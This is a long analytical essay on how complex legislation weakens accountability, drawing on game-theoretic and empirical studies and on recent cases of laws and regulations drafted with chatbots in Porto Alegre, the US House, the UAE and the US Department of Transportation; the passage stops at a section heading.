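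The chocolate-milk passage shows that drafters are right to be careful with the protected words. The plain version replaces the seller's duty to "tender" the milk with a duty to "deliver" it. In American sales law, a seller tenders goods by making them available to the buyer in the agreed way, even if the buyer then refuses them. The plain version may therefore require more of the seller. It could have kept "tender" and still removed the embedded clauses, leaving only one difficult word in the passage.

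Word order is harder to defend on grounds of precision. In *A Comparative Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don't Already Know*, Adams argues that it is useful to define a term where it comes up, and that it would be "preposterous" to give this up just because the definition falls mid-sentence. That is an argument from convenience, and the same definition works in a separate sentence. The main risk is that a drafter will move a condition to the wrong place. In the invented tax provision, section 12 can excuse only people who started trading during the year. If the drafter moved "unless section 12 applies" to the end of the first sentence of the plain version, section 12 could excuse everyone. Someone has to check each rewrite for such errors, but they are a poor reason to keep the original sentence.

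The survey of lawyers adds less to this debate than it seems to, because it collected opinions on enforceability and no court ruled on the excerpts. Adams also points out that if two versions mean the same thing, they must be equally enforceable, which makes the survey question unnecessary. According to the University of Texas post, the contracts in the 2022 collection were commercial agreements between businesses with lawyers, for whom rewriting might not be worth the cost. That reasoning doesn't apply to laws that also bind people without lawyers, such as a tax deadline for self-employed carpenters.

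### What this means for models trained on statutes

Presidents have told US agencies to write more plainly since Richard Nixon asked for "layman's terms" around 1972. Scientific American reports that Martínez and two colleagues examined federal legislation going back to 1951 and found that jargon and mid-sentence definitions had not become less common. A language model learns to write by predicting the next words in existing text, so any model trained on federal statutes has learned from decades of sentences with clauses embedded in the middle.

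People with no legal training produced the same structures when simply asked to write a law. If they were imitating legal text, as Adams suspects, a model is likely to do the same, because it has processed far more legal text than any of them. This is an inference from how people write, since Martínez and colleagues made participants promise not to use a language model and excluded those who appeared to have used one. Their method would work just as well on models. A researcher could give a model the same eight crimes, ask for a law and a tour guide's description of each, and count the embedded clauses. Asking for a law in plain English as well would show whether an instruction is enough to make the model avoid them.

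The tour-guide result also suggests that a drafter could ask a model to explain a proposed rule to a visitor, then turn the explanation into a provision, checking terms such as "tender" along the way. Legislative counsel rarely have time to rewrite every sentence of a long bill, but a model can do it in minutes, so difficult wording could become easy to remove. The substance would still be difficult, because a faithful rewrite of a bill with forty exceptions keeps all forty. If the model drops one, a legislator who finds every sentence easy to read may not notice.

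## What complexity does to accountability

A legislator who votes for a bill answers to voters for its effects, even if a civil servant, a lobbyist or a language model wrote it. Accountability means that people with power have to justify how they used it, and can lose office or reputation if they can't. To refuse a bad bill or defend a good one, a legislator has to know what it does, and a complex bill leaves much of that knowledge with the drafter. *Complexity and the Reform Process* (Morelli and Foarta, 2021) quotes Senator Eugene Millikin, who complained in 1950 that only the Social Security agency had the basic information about a proposed reform of the program.

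### Drafters who offer needless complexity

Morelli and Foarta describe the problem as a game between an agency and a politician. The agency drafts a reform, which it will also have to carry out, and the politician accepts or rejects it. The reform can be simple, with one rule for everyone, or complex, with different rules for different cases. An earlier version of the work, *Equilibrium Reforms and Endogenous Complexity* (Morelli and Foarta, 2020), gives the example of a government in an economic crisis, which could cut everyone's taxes or offer tax credits to selected industries.

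The agency knows whether conditions suit a simple or a complex reform (for example, whether the crisis has hit the whole economy or only a few industries) and whether it can run a complex scheme. The politician knows neither, but can see which kind of reform is on offer and gets an imperfect signal about the conditions. The agency only wants the politician to approve the reform, while the politician wants a reform that works.

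The table uses the values behind Morelli and Foarta's charts to show what the politician gains or loses by accepting a reform. Rejecting the reform counts as zero.

| Reform | Conditions suit | From a capable agency | From a weak agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | +1 | +1 |
| Simple | Complex | −1 | −1 |
| Complex | Simple | +0.65 | −1.35 |
| Complex | Complex | +1 | −1 |

Suppose 100 agencies, 48 capable and 52 weak, each propose a reform, and conditions call for a complex reform at half the agencies in each group. If every agency proposed what conditions called for, politicians would receive 24 complex reforms from capable agencies and 26 from weak ones. Counting each reform from a capable agency as +1 and each from a weak agency as −1, accepting all 50 would score 24 − 26 = −2. A politician who couldn't tell the agencies apart would do better to reject every complex reform,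 which would score 0.

Now suppose the capable agencies propose complex reforms whatever the conditions. Politicians receive 74 complex reforms, and accepting them all scores

(24 × 1) + (24 × 0.65) − (26 × 1) = 13.6

Politicians now gain by accepting complex reforms, so the 26 from weak agencies pass along with the rest. Only 24 of the 74 complex reforms are both necessary and well run, and those 24 would be the only ones to pass if politicians could see which agencies were capable.

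In this example, better information about the conditions would also lead the politician to approve fewer complex reforms. If the politician's signal is right 75% of the time, complex reforms are worth accepting whatever the signal. If the signal is right 90% of the time, complex reforms are not worth accepting when it indicates complex conditions, because too many of them then come from weak agencies. The score for those cases is (2.4 × 0.65) + 21.6 − 23.4, or −0.24. The politician would refuse those reforms, and the agencies would turn to simple ones instead.

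Any one capable agency gains less from proposing a complex reform than Morelli and Foarta's term "pandering" suggests. The politician in this outcome accepts every proposal, so the agency could switch to a simple reform and still get its way. The game has several possible outcomes, and Morelli and Foarta select the one best for the politician. They also judge reforms mainly by their value to the politician, who may like an exemption because it spares local voters. A complex reform could therefore count as efficient in the game and still be bad for the country.

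### How complexity builds on itself

The game repeats, with a new agency and a new politician each time. Passing a complex reform makes the next politician's signal less reliable, because a new proposal then has to fit into a more complicated body of law, while passing a simple reform makes the signal more reliable.

Complexity doesn't always keep growing. In the example above, about three-quarters of the reforms that pass are complex, so the signal becomes less accurate. Once it is right only about 66% of the time, politicians give it so little weight that they will accept a simple reform even when the signal is against it. Weak agencies then no longer need to propose complex reforms. About three-quarters of new reforms are simple, the law becomes clearer, and the cycle starts again.

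With different numbers, the clean-up never happens. If conditions suit complex reforms 70% of the time and 55 in 100 agencies are capable, politicians keep accepting complex reforms until their signal is no better than a coin toss. Morelli and Foarta call this a complexity trap. It arises when everyone expects complex reforms to be necessary but nobody can be sure the agency can run them, which fairly describes tax or financial regulation.

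Their main remedy is to make it easier to see how capable agencies are. They warn that telling politicians more about who will bear the cost of a reform could backfire by making them more willing to accept complex reforms. If drafters stay in their posts and want to build a reputation, the capable ones have an extra reason to choose complex reforms, because running one successfully proves their skill.

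Politicians could instead draft everything themselves, but they would lose the agency's knowledge. In Costa's *Regulatory Complexity Is Not Always a Bad Thing*, an article on the 2025 version of the research, Morelli and Foarta say that merging the two roles removes the incentive to pander but also makes efficient complex policies less likely.

### Regulators who approve arguments they don't understand

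In *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, Hakenes and Schnabel (2013) try to explain why increasingly sophisticated bank regulation failed to prevent the financial crisis. International rules had let banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, and some ended up with capital worth as little as 2% of their assets before any adjustment for risk.

In their game, a bank knows whether it is good or bad, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants to impose strict rules only on bad banks. Hakenes and Schnabel compare the bank's search for an argument against strict rules to drawing balls from an urn. Green balls are arguments against strict rules and red balls are arguments for them. In their numerical example, 80% of a good bank's balls are green, compared with 20% of a bad bank's. Each draw costs money, and a bad bank needs four times as many draws on average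 to get a green ball, so a bank that produces one is more likely to be good.

Arguments also differ in complexity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank understands arguments up to 0.7. Half of regulators understand every argument, but the other half understand only those up to 0.5. The bank can therefore show a regulator in the second group a red ball with a complexity of 0.6, and the regulator can't tell what colour it is.

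The weak regulator could impose strict rules anyway, but this would reveal their lack of skill, because a skilled regulator would have either accepted the argument or refuted it. The regulator's future pay depends on seeming skilled. Approving the argument hides the lack of skill unless the bank gets into trouble, and even then the regulator may just look unlucky, since skilled regulators sometimes approve banks that fail. If reputation is valuable enough, weak regulators approve every such argument.

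In the example, society loses 4.4 from strict rules and 10 from a crisis at a lightly regulated bank, so a regulator should spare a bank from strict rules only if it is at least 60% likely to be good. Among the banks that skilled regulators spare, 60% are good. For weak regulators, the share falls towards 50% as banks become more sophisticated. Half of all banks were good to begin with, so at 50% a weak regulator has learned nothing from the bank's argument.

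The result depends on regulators having a reputation to protect, because ignorance does harm in this game only when someone has a reason to hide it. Without that concern, weak regulators admit their limits, accept only arguments they can follow, and make decisions as good as those of skilled regulators.

Hakenes and Schnabel suggest simpler rules, such as a minimum capital ratio that doesn't depend on risk, as well as better pay for regulators and protection from career pressure. They don't test whether regulators approved banks' risk models to save face. Martin Hellwig, the economist who coined the phrase "regulatory capture by sophistication", thinks instead that the regulators were so impressed by the banks' techniques that they forgot that banks and the public want different things. If so, protecting regulators from career pressure would have made little difference.

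### When only the industry understands the field

A rule can be hard to judge even when nobody intended it to be. In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), the political scientist Nolan McCarty considers fields where the regulated firm has most of the knowledge about a policy's effects. A legislature decides whether to delegate regulation to an agency, which can learn about the field only by watching how the firm regulates itself. McCarty finds that the more complex the policy, the closer the outcome is to what the firm wants.

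When an agency's aims differ from a firm's, the firm invests less in regulating itself because it fears that the agency will use what it learns to impose rules the firm dislikes. The agency learns by watching those efforts, so a tougher agency may have less to learn from.

Giving an agency more staff and stronger powers, the usual response to a regulatory failure, will achieve little if the agency gets all its information about the industry from the industry itself. McCarty (2013), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, describes three positions in the debate after the financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the banks, opponents wanted the government to keep out, and a middle group wanted to leave the industry's structure alone and strengthen the agencies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed the middle group.

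### What legislators admit

All three theories assume that the people who approve rules know less than those who propose them. *Don't Be Silly* draws on Jones's 2009 interviews with 49 legislators, staff, officials and journalists at the US Congress, the British Parliament in Westminster and the Scottish Parliament. Jones asked whether legislators have time to read every bill before voting on it. Fourteen of 16 people at Westminster said no, as did 9 of 14 in Scotland and 9 of 10 in Washington. A congressional chief of staff said that any member who claims to read every bill "is lying right to your face".

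Answers about whether legislators understand bills were more mixed. Five of the ten people who answered at Westminster said legislators usually don't fully understand the bills they vote on, and another three said they only sometimes do. Most respondents at the Scottish Parliament thought members understood bills fairly well, partly because committees examine them closely. One Scottish bill drafter disagreed entirely and said the dangerous members are the ones who think they understand.

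Jones thinks none of this is a problem, and opposes rules that would make legislators read bills before voting. Members don't become experts on farming and immigration by winning an election, but they can rely on colleagues, committees and staff who know the subject. Jones is more concerned about where members get advice on how to vote.

That is a reasonable defence of dividing up the work, and it means a critic should check whether legislators have a source independent of the bill's drafter. A legislator who hasn't read a tax bill can still answer for it if a trusted aide has read it and can explain it. But if the aide relied on the drafter's summary, the legislator has no independent source.

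The interviews are weak evidence about how often either happens. They included only two members of Congress, and most of the other Washington interviewees were journalists, several of whom said they were guessing. The interviews do suggest that legislators feel less pressure to hide their ignorance than the regulators in Hakenes and Schnabel's game. But Jones doesn't name any of the legislators, and admitting ignorance is much easier in an anonymous interview than in a committee room.

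### How voters respond to complex proposals

Swiss citizens regularly vote on laws themselves. In *Complex Ballot Propositions, Individual Voting Behavior, and Status quo Bias*, Hessami and Resnjanskij (2018) studied 223 federal referendums held between 1981 and 2010. They measured each proposal's complexity by the number of words the government's official booklet used to explain and debate it, and combined this with surveys of how people voted.

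Moving from a proposal at the 10th percentile of complexity to one at the 90th lowered approval by 5.6 percentage points. A drop of that size would have defeated another 12% of the proposals. The effect was the same for people who hadn't used the booklet, so the booklet's length doesn't explain the effect.

Complexity also kept some people from voting, especially those who would have rejected a proposal because it was hard to follow. Their abstention reduced complexity's effect on the result, and Hessami and Resnjanskij calculate that ignoring it would have led them to overestimate that effect by almost half. Less educated citizens were more likely both to abstain and to vote no, and the gap between them and highly educated citizens was twice as wide for the most complex proposals as for the simplest, so complexity shifted influence towards the educated.

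These results seem to contradict Morelli and Foarta, whose drafters use complexity to win approval. Swiss voters tended to reject proposals they found complex, and Hessami and Resnjanskij found evidence that the government did not adjust complexity to steer them. One likely reason for the difference is that voters decide in secret. They can reject a proposal they don't understand without risking a promotion, whereas a legislator who votes no may have to explain why to party leaders. Voters also have no reason to trust that a complex proposal comes from a capable agency.

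Voters who routinely reject complex proposals protect themselves from tricks, but this doesn't by itself hold drafters to account. They reject good reforms with necessary exceptions along with bad ones, and the drafters of the good ones learn only that their proposals were too long.

### Too many laws in Italy

Gratton, Guiso, Michelacci and Morelli studied Italian lawmaking from 1948 to 2017. According to Morelli and Foarta's summary, laws became more complex and worse after 1992, when Italian politics became less stable. Politicians could expect shorter careers, and voters had to judge them before their laws had taken full effect. An incompetent politician could therefore look hard-working by getting a bad law passed, then leave office before anyone saw its effects.

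The bad laws made the bureaucracy less efficient, which encouraged more of them. According to VoxEU, if officials are too slow to carry out laws in time, politicians have an incentive to propose bad ones just to show effort.

In Italy, weak accountability came before the added legal complexity. Voters couldn't judge results in time, politicians responded by passing more laws, and the extra complexity made results even harder to deliver. Shorter sentences or a limit on the length of bills would not have fixed the original problem, because politicians would still have gained from passing laws that nobody had time to test.

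### More law and more growth in the American states

Research on American states points the other way. *More Laws, More Growth?* (Ash, Morelli and Vannoni, 2022) counted the legal provisions in the laws that all 50 states passed between 1965 and 2012, and found that passing more provisions raised economic growth on average, with both wages and profits rising.

A growing economy may produce more laws, so a simple comparison between states would prove little. Ash and colleagues therefore used waves of lawmaking in other states. If many states start to legislate on banking, for instance, a state whose laws already dealt heavily with banking will probably add more. Those additions have a cause unrelated to the state's own economy. The method fails if whatever set off the wave also affected growth in that state directly, as a new technology might. Ash and colleagues ran several checks for this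 kind of problem, and the result held.

The effect came from conditional clauses, which use words such as "if" and "except" and also make a statute harder to follow. This may be because a rule with exceptions can fit different businesses, while a blanket rule imposes costs on some of them for no benefit. The effect was larger when the economic outlook was uncertain and in states that had less law to begin with. The larger effect in states with less law fits the idea that each addition is harder to judge when it joins a large body of law.

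This is limited evidence about accountability, because growth measures results, and a state could prosper under laws that its legislators never understood. The count also includes provisions that remove regulation, such as the detailed provisions of a 2005 Texas law to deregulate local telephone companies. Ash and colleagues also cite research on the whole United States linking a longer code of federal regulations to slower growth.

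Their explanation for the difference between the states and Italy does bear on accountability. States compete for businesses, which can leave if the laws are bad, and they can see how a reform has worked elsewhere before copying it. State politicians also have less to gain from re-election, and so less reason to pass laws for show. The response of businesses and the results in other states give legislators some evidence about a complex bill besides what its drafter tells them.

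Morelli and Foarta argue that their game can explain both countries, because political instability lowered the expected quality of Italian proposals into the range where needless complexity thrives, while competition raised it in the American states. The explanation is plausible, but they fitted it to results they already knew, and Morelli is an author of all three works. A better test would be to estimate the quality of proposals in another country first, then predict whether its complex laws do harm.

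### Complexity as the price of listening

Some complexity comes from democracy. In *Complex laws are the price of inclusive democracy*, Hurka presents it as a downside of letting many interests take part in making policy. Hurka leads a research group that studies the causes and effects of complex policy in the European Union.

A tax deadline shows why this is reasonable. At its simplest, the law sets one date with no exceptions. People who fall ill will ask to be excused, and people who started trading halfway through the year will ask for more time. Each exception granted makes the law longer, but it also helps someone, such as a carpenter who spent a week in hospital. A legislature that refused every exception would keep the statute simpler by ignoring the people who had asked.

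Inclusion doesn't justify every exception. A well-funded lobby can obtain one as easily as hospital patients can, and probably more easily. Counting exceptions doesn't show which are justified, so someone has to ask who wanted each one and what would happen without it. When an exception was bargained for, there are at least people who can answer those questions. If a farmers' union obtained an exemption, a committee can call the union as a witness and ask its opponents to reply.

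### When complexity damages accountability

This evidence gives little support for limiting complexity itself. The harm depends on whether the person who approves a rule can judge it without relying on the drafter. That is possible when a committee has its own experts, a neighbouring state has tried the same reform, or an opponent has read the bill. A two-page exemption that only one company understands may therefore do more harm than a 900-page bill that can be checked in one of these ways.

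The approver must also be able to refuse without being penalized. Hakenes and Schnabel's weak regulators make good decisions once they can admit what they don't understand. A committee that routinely asked drafters for a simpler explanation would remove some of the stigma of admitting confusion, and doing so would take little effort.

Italian voters had to judge politicians before the effects of their laws were known, and the more complex a law is, the longer it usually takes to find out whether it works. Complexity is therefore most dangerous where the people who approved a law will have left their posts by then.

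Plain wording helps with only part of this. A clearer text may let a legislator see that a bill contains an exemption for one industry, but not whether the industry needs it or whether the tax office can administer it.

### How far the theories apply to an AI drafter

The drafter's motive transfers least well to AI systems. The agency in Morelli and Foarta's game wants its reform to pass, and the bank in Hakenes and Schnabel's wants to avoid strict rules. A language model has no career to advance or capital to protect, but the person instructing it often does, and can ask for the version most likely to pass. Developers also train these systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards text that people approve of. That could favour drafts that look thorough over simple ones, although this is a guess when applied to legislation.

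The games also assume that the drafter knows the truth and keeps it private. A language model may have no information on whether the tax office can run a scheme with forty exceptions. It could produce a needlessly complex bill because the statutes in its training data are needlessly complex. Punishing or rewarding the drafter, which might work on an official, would then have no effect, and questioning it might not reveal the truth either.

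Whatever the motive, the legislator still knows too little to judge the draft without help, and each complex law that passes still makes the next one harder to assess. The person approving the draft also still has a reputation to protect. A regulator can now ask a chatbot a basic question in private without losing face, which might ease the pressure that Hakenes and Schnabel describe. But the answer is an independent check only if it comes from a different system than the one that wrote the draft.

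The most important change could be that arguments take less effort to produce. In Hakenes and Schnabel's game, an argument is informative because it is hard to find and bad banks have to search longer for one. When arguments become easier to find, bad banks can produce them too, and each one reveals less. Skilled regulators respond by demanding more complex arguments, which weak regulators are less able to follow. Language models make it easy to write a long, technical case for almost any exemption, so an agency that used to treat a detailed submission as a sign of a serious concern will need another sign.

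McCarty's argument applies most directly to the regulation of AI companies. These companies know more about their systems than any agency does, and an agency that uses those systems to draft its rules will depend on the industry for tools as well as information.

Morelli and Foarta's remedy may be easier to apply to an AI drafter than to a human one. A legislature can't ask a civil servant to draft the same bill a hundred times, but it can ask a language model to do so and then count the unnecessary exceptions. The test would measure only drafting skill, not whether an agency can run the resulting scheme, which is the kind of capacity that matters in the game.

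An AI drafter could also weaken the argument that laws need to be complex to accommodate different groups. That argument depends on someone having asked for each exception. If a language model adds an exception because similar statutes contain it, a committee has no union or patients' group to question about it. Only the person who submitted the draft can explain the exception, and that person may not have noticed it.

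## What has happened when AI drafted laws and regulations

### A water-meter ordinance in Porto Alegre

In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre enacted a law drafted by ChatGPT, including a provision that nobody had requested. Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, wanted to stop the water department from charging residents to replace stolen meters, so he typed a 289-character request into ChatGPT. The answer took 15 seconds, according to Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that it contained eight articles and a statement of reasons. The unrequested provision exempted owners from paying the water bill until the department had replaced the meter. Rosário thought this was a good idea and kept it, "even though it wasn't mine".

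Under that clause, a household without a meter gets free water until the department installs one. This gives the department a good reason to hurry, but other customers or the city's taxpayers presumably cover the cost of any delay. A councillor might happily vote for that, but one who wanted to know why the clause was there, or whether another city had tried it, would have learned little from the sponsor.

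The council passed the ordinance unanimously in October. The Independent reports that Rosário hadn't told his 35 colleagues where the text came from and revealed it only after the mayor had signed. He believed the council would have refused to vote on the proposal if he had told them. According to To Vima's *The city that's trying to replace politicians with computers*, he had also picked a boring subject so that the law would pass easily. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that anyone examined the text closely.

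Rosário told reporters that he presented the text without making a single change. The first draft was incomplete because ChatGPT had reached its length limit. Rosário didn't notice until the council's drafting section warned him, and he then went back to ChatGPT for the rest. His claim can still be true if ChatGPT wrote every word. No other check is known to have caught anything, and a missing ending is about the easiest error to spot.

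Rosário argued in his defence that councillors routinely copy a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does the same in its own way. But a councillor who copies from a named city can ask officials there whether the law worked, whereas ChatGPT's draft didn't name a city to ask. The council president, Hamilton Sossmeier, accepted that no law forbade what Rosário had done but called it a "dangerous precedent", because later laws might be more complex and have other kinds of impact.

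Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold, who disclosed in a 2023 bill that ChatGPT had helped draft it, said the chatbot had produced 70% of what his office needed. His staff had to supply the rest, so they at least knew the draft was unfinished.

### The lawyers who draft for the US House

Members of the US House of Representatives can send ideas or draft bill text to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, a nonpartisan group of lawyers. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, told a House subcommittee that the office prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress (2023 to early 2025), almost three times the 10,564 that members introduced. The office also prepared 21,484 amendments. It had 68 attorneys in the second year of that Congress, so they prepared an average of about 760 bills and amendments each over two years, or three every two working days.

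The strain began before chatbots. Members introduced 7,401 bills in the 115th Congress (2017–2019), and the number rose by 43% over the next six years. The office's staff of attorneys grew at about the same rate, from 47 to 68, but their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 11.4. The office's total drafting experience, roughly estimated as the number of attorneys times their average experience, grew by only 6%. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) likewise treats the recent flood of AI drafts as the latest stage of a longer decline.

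When Burke testified again in March 2026, the office had 78 attorneys, 58% of whom had served for less than ten years, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. "In the near term, we are bracing for AI to expand our workload," Burke wrote.

Five months later, Politico reported that the office was now doing the extra work. It interviewed eight people who work or have worked with the office, and four congressional staffers said that drafting with AI was becoming routine. The most widely repeated claim was that the office spends longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would writing them from scratch.

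The Next Web attributes that claim to one unnamed person who has advised the office on technology. Other outlets made the claim sound firmer when they repeated it. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* attributes it to Politico's "sources", in the plural. The claim comes without any timings.

Burke's testimony gives this some support. He told the subcommittee that text produced outside the office, whether by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. The difficulty predates AI, since lobbyists and advocacy groups have long sent members ready-made bills, but chatbots let many more people do so.

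In the first 13 months of the 119th Congress, the office received 23,239 requests, 5.7% more than the 21,979 it received in the same part of the previous Congress. Gizmodo's *'It's Absolutely Terrifying': AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills in Congress* puts a 72% rise in its subheading, but that figure covers only the first 60 days, in early 2025 (5,623 requests against 3,271 two years earlier). Over the rest of the 13 months, the office received about 6% fewer requests than in the same part of the previous Congress (17,616 against 18,708). These figures stop in early 2026, so they can't show what happened in the months before Politico's report, but they don't show a flood of AI-driven requests in 2025.

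They also don't show how much work each request took. If more requests arrived with a chatbot's draft attached, the workload could have grown while the number of requests stayed level. The office would need to record which requests came with text, who or what wrote it, and how many hours an attorney spent on each request.

Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had been put to a vote in either chamber. A widely copied story in which the office installs an AI system and 23 bills pass unread is satire.

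### Why a draft can be slower to fix than to write

An attorney who starts with a blank page first asks the member's staff what the bill should do. Burke describes these shared drafting sessions as the main way his office teaches staff to understand and explain legislation, so that they can advise members on it. A draft that looks finished makes this conversation seem unnecessary. The attorney then has to work out the policy from the text and find out whether someone chose each odd phrase deliberately.

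Engadget relays a complaint from Politico's report that staff who draft with AI no longer learn the issue "as deeply". A staffer who pastes in a chatbot's answer about who should qualify for a grant, instead of debating it with an attorney, may be unable to answer questions in committee without asking the chatbot again.

The errors are small. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI struggles to choose between a tax credit, a tax deduction, a tax exclusion and a grant. All four are ways to give people money, and a bill using the wrong one would still read well.

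Suppose a member wants to help self-employed carpenters buy $1,000 of safety equipment. One carpenter owes $3,000 in income tax and pays 12% on her last dollar of income. Another earns too little to owe income tax. The table covers only income tax, with a credit that can't exceed the tax owed and a grant that is tax-free.

| What the bill provides | Value to the carpenter who owes $3,000 | Value to the carpenter who owes nothing |
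|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 tax credit | $1,000 | $0 |
| A $1,000 tax deduction | $120 | $0 |
| A tax exclusion for $1,000 of aid | $120, if someone else gives her the aid | $0 |
| A $1,000 grant | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the member wanted to help the poorest carpenters, only the grant works, and it needs an agency to run it and money from Congress. An attorney who doesn't know the aim of the bill can't tell from the word "deduction" that the member meant something else.

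Definitions can do similar damage. One person who works with the office gave Politico the example of a bill that defines "State" as the 50 states. If the bill then tells a department to make grants "to each State", Washington DC and tribal nations get nothing. The definition is short and easy to read, but an official who knew that Congress had meant to include DC would still have trouble finding authority to send the money.

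A wrong citation is harder to see when the section it cites exists. Imagine a tax statute in which section 12 sets the penalty for a late return and section 21 charges interest on unpaid tax. Congress wants to spare people who were in hospital on the filing date from the penalty, but a model drafts, "Section 21 does not apply to a person who was in hospital on the filing date." Those people would escape the interest but still owe the penalty. The mistake can survive because the sentence makes sense. If the statute had no section 21, the first careful reader would notice the mistake, and a court might correct it.

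Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, told Politico that incorrect references would introduce "thousands of bugs" into the legal system. Like a software bug, a faulty provision may affect others that depend on it. But while a wrong reference often crashes a program as soon as someone runs it, one in a statute may have no effect until a person in the relevant circumstances files a late return.

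People make these mistakes too. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered tax credits for health insurance bought through an exchange "established by the State". Opponents argued that this excluded everyone in the 34 states that used the federal exchange. Millions of people couldn't be sure of their credits for years, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to three in *King v. Burwell* (2015). A fair judgement of AI drafting would therefore compare its error rate with those of hurried staffers and lobbyists, as well as the office's best attorneys.

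Better models will probably remove some of these errors sooner than others. A model with access to the current US Code can check that section 21 deals with interest, but it has nowhere to look up whether the member wanted to include tribal nations if nobody in the member's office has considered the question. It could ask, as a good human drafter would, but a staffer in a hurry can tell it to assume an answer.

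### What the House allows and who discloses it

House rules let staff use chatbots for official work, including writing bills. Under current guidance, AI may not finalise legislation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). A staffer who breaks the rules could in theory lose access to the tools or be fired, fined or imprisoned. Nobody the reporters asked could name anyone the House or Senate had formally disciplined for it, and most staffers said they didn't know the rules. *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Wilson, 2026) also describes staff who are unsure what they may do.

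The ban on finalising is hard to apply even for someone who knows about it. A staffer has arguably finalised a chatbot's bill whether they read it once, change a comma and submit it, or spend two days checking every reference first.

In June 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that revealed the office's use of AI. A staffer had copied too much, so the summary's first line included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna replied that most staff use AI, and said her office had used it for the summary but not the amendment. Gizmodo reports that an earlier post, since deleted, seemed to confirm that Claude had at least edited the amendment. The public record doesn't settle which account is right.

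Whoever submitted this summary had apparently not read its first line. Even summaries matter, because few people could have read all of the more than 1,387 amendments that members filed to the 2025 defence bill. If a summary leaves out a condition, most members will never find it.

Another staffer told Politico that people who use AI tend not to mention it because it still feels taboo. Offices set their own limits. Senator Elissa Slotkin lets staff use AI to speed up their work but not to produce final products, and her office makes unannounced checks. A former senior Republican House aide said his office had "a free-for-all".

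Many state legislatures have no policy on using AI. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff and uses AI for policy research, speeches and writing legislation. Monique Priestley, a state representative in Vermont, regularly uses language models to summarise bills and explain them to the public, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*. For a legislator with no researchers, these tools may be the only help available, and a ban would mostly benefit colleagues who can afford staff. But a legislator without staff may also have nobody else to check what the AI produces.

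### The United Arab Emirates' plan

The United Arab Emirates has announced plans that go further than those of any of these legislatures. On 14 April 2025 its government announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones, and created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run the work. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) describes a database that would combine laws with court judgments and records of government services, track the effects of each law, and suggest changes. The government expected the system to make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

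That number was a projection, and the government has not since published a measured result. In May 2025 it held an introductory session for more than 120 officials (UAE Government, *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem*, 2025). In January 2026 it launched a white paper at the World Economic Forum in Davos, written with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC. The announcement (UAE Government, 2026) describes a "digital twin" of the country's whole legal system that would monitor events, propose amendments and simulate their effects, but it doesn't identify any law that the AI system has drafted.

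Maryam Al Hammadi, the minister in charge, has said that the UAE government updated 90% of federal legislation. The UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* describes that update as groundwork for the AI system, which the government was still developing, so the 90% figure is not a result of the system.

The projected speed-up also depends on what the government counts. Suppose officials take ten months to make a law, three writing the text and seven consulting, reviewing and approving it. A model that wrote the text instantly would save 30%. To save 70%, the government would also have to cut the other seven months to three. Some of that time may be wasted, but ministries and businesses use some of it to find clauses that won't work.

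The white paper addresses this risk. Its principles put "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law", according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*. An authorised person would remain in command at every critical point, and the system would look for gaps, conflicts and redundant rules that people struggle to detect. A government that used the system mainly to find these problems could end up with clearer law.

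Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, nevertheless expects the rules for businesses to change more often. Frequent change is one of the ways Fuller's King Rex failed to make law, and even coherent amendments can arrive too quickly for people to learn them. Much would also depend on who the authorised people are. The country's Federal National Council mainly advises on bills, so most of the checking would happen inside the government that wants the law. Publishing a few of the system's drafts beside the versions officials approved would let outsiders see how much the reviewers change.

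### Regulations drafted with Gemini

Agencies can also use AI to write the far larger body of regulations. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. At a staff demonstration in December 2025, a presenter suggested Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing and produce a proposed rule in minutes or seconds. At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He added that the department didn't need perfect rules or even very good ones, only rules that were "good enough". Staff said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

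In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency announces and explains a planned rule. One attendee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the legally binding part. Without that text, an airline would not have known what it had to do, however good the rest of the document was.

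The presenter reportedly dismissed much of the explanation that usually accompanies a rule as "word salad" that Gemini could easily supply, but courts and regulated companies rely on that explanation. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, respond to the significant ones and give reasons for the final version. A court can strike down a rule if those reasons don't support it. An airline's lawyers also use the explanation to learn how the agency understands an unclear term. If a model writes the explanation after officials have settled the rule, it may contain plausible reasons that nobody at the agency held.

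The comment process is a safeguard that the Porto Alegre council did not have. Airlines and unions read the rules that affect them and employ people who can spot mistakes. But they can find mistakes only in the drafts they read, and an agency that can produce a draft in 20 minutes can publish more than outsiders can study. A rule on aircraft inspection also has to meet a higher standard to be "good enough" than a rule on a reporting form.

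### How to test the drafts

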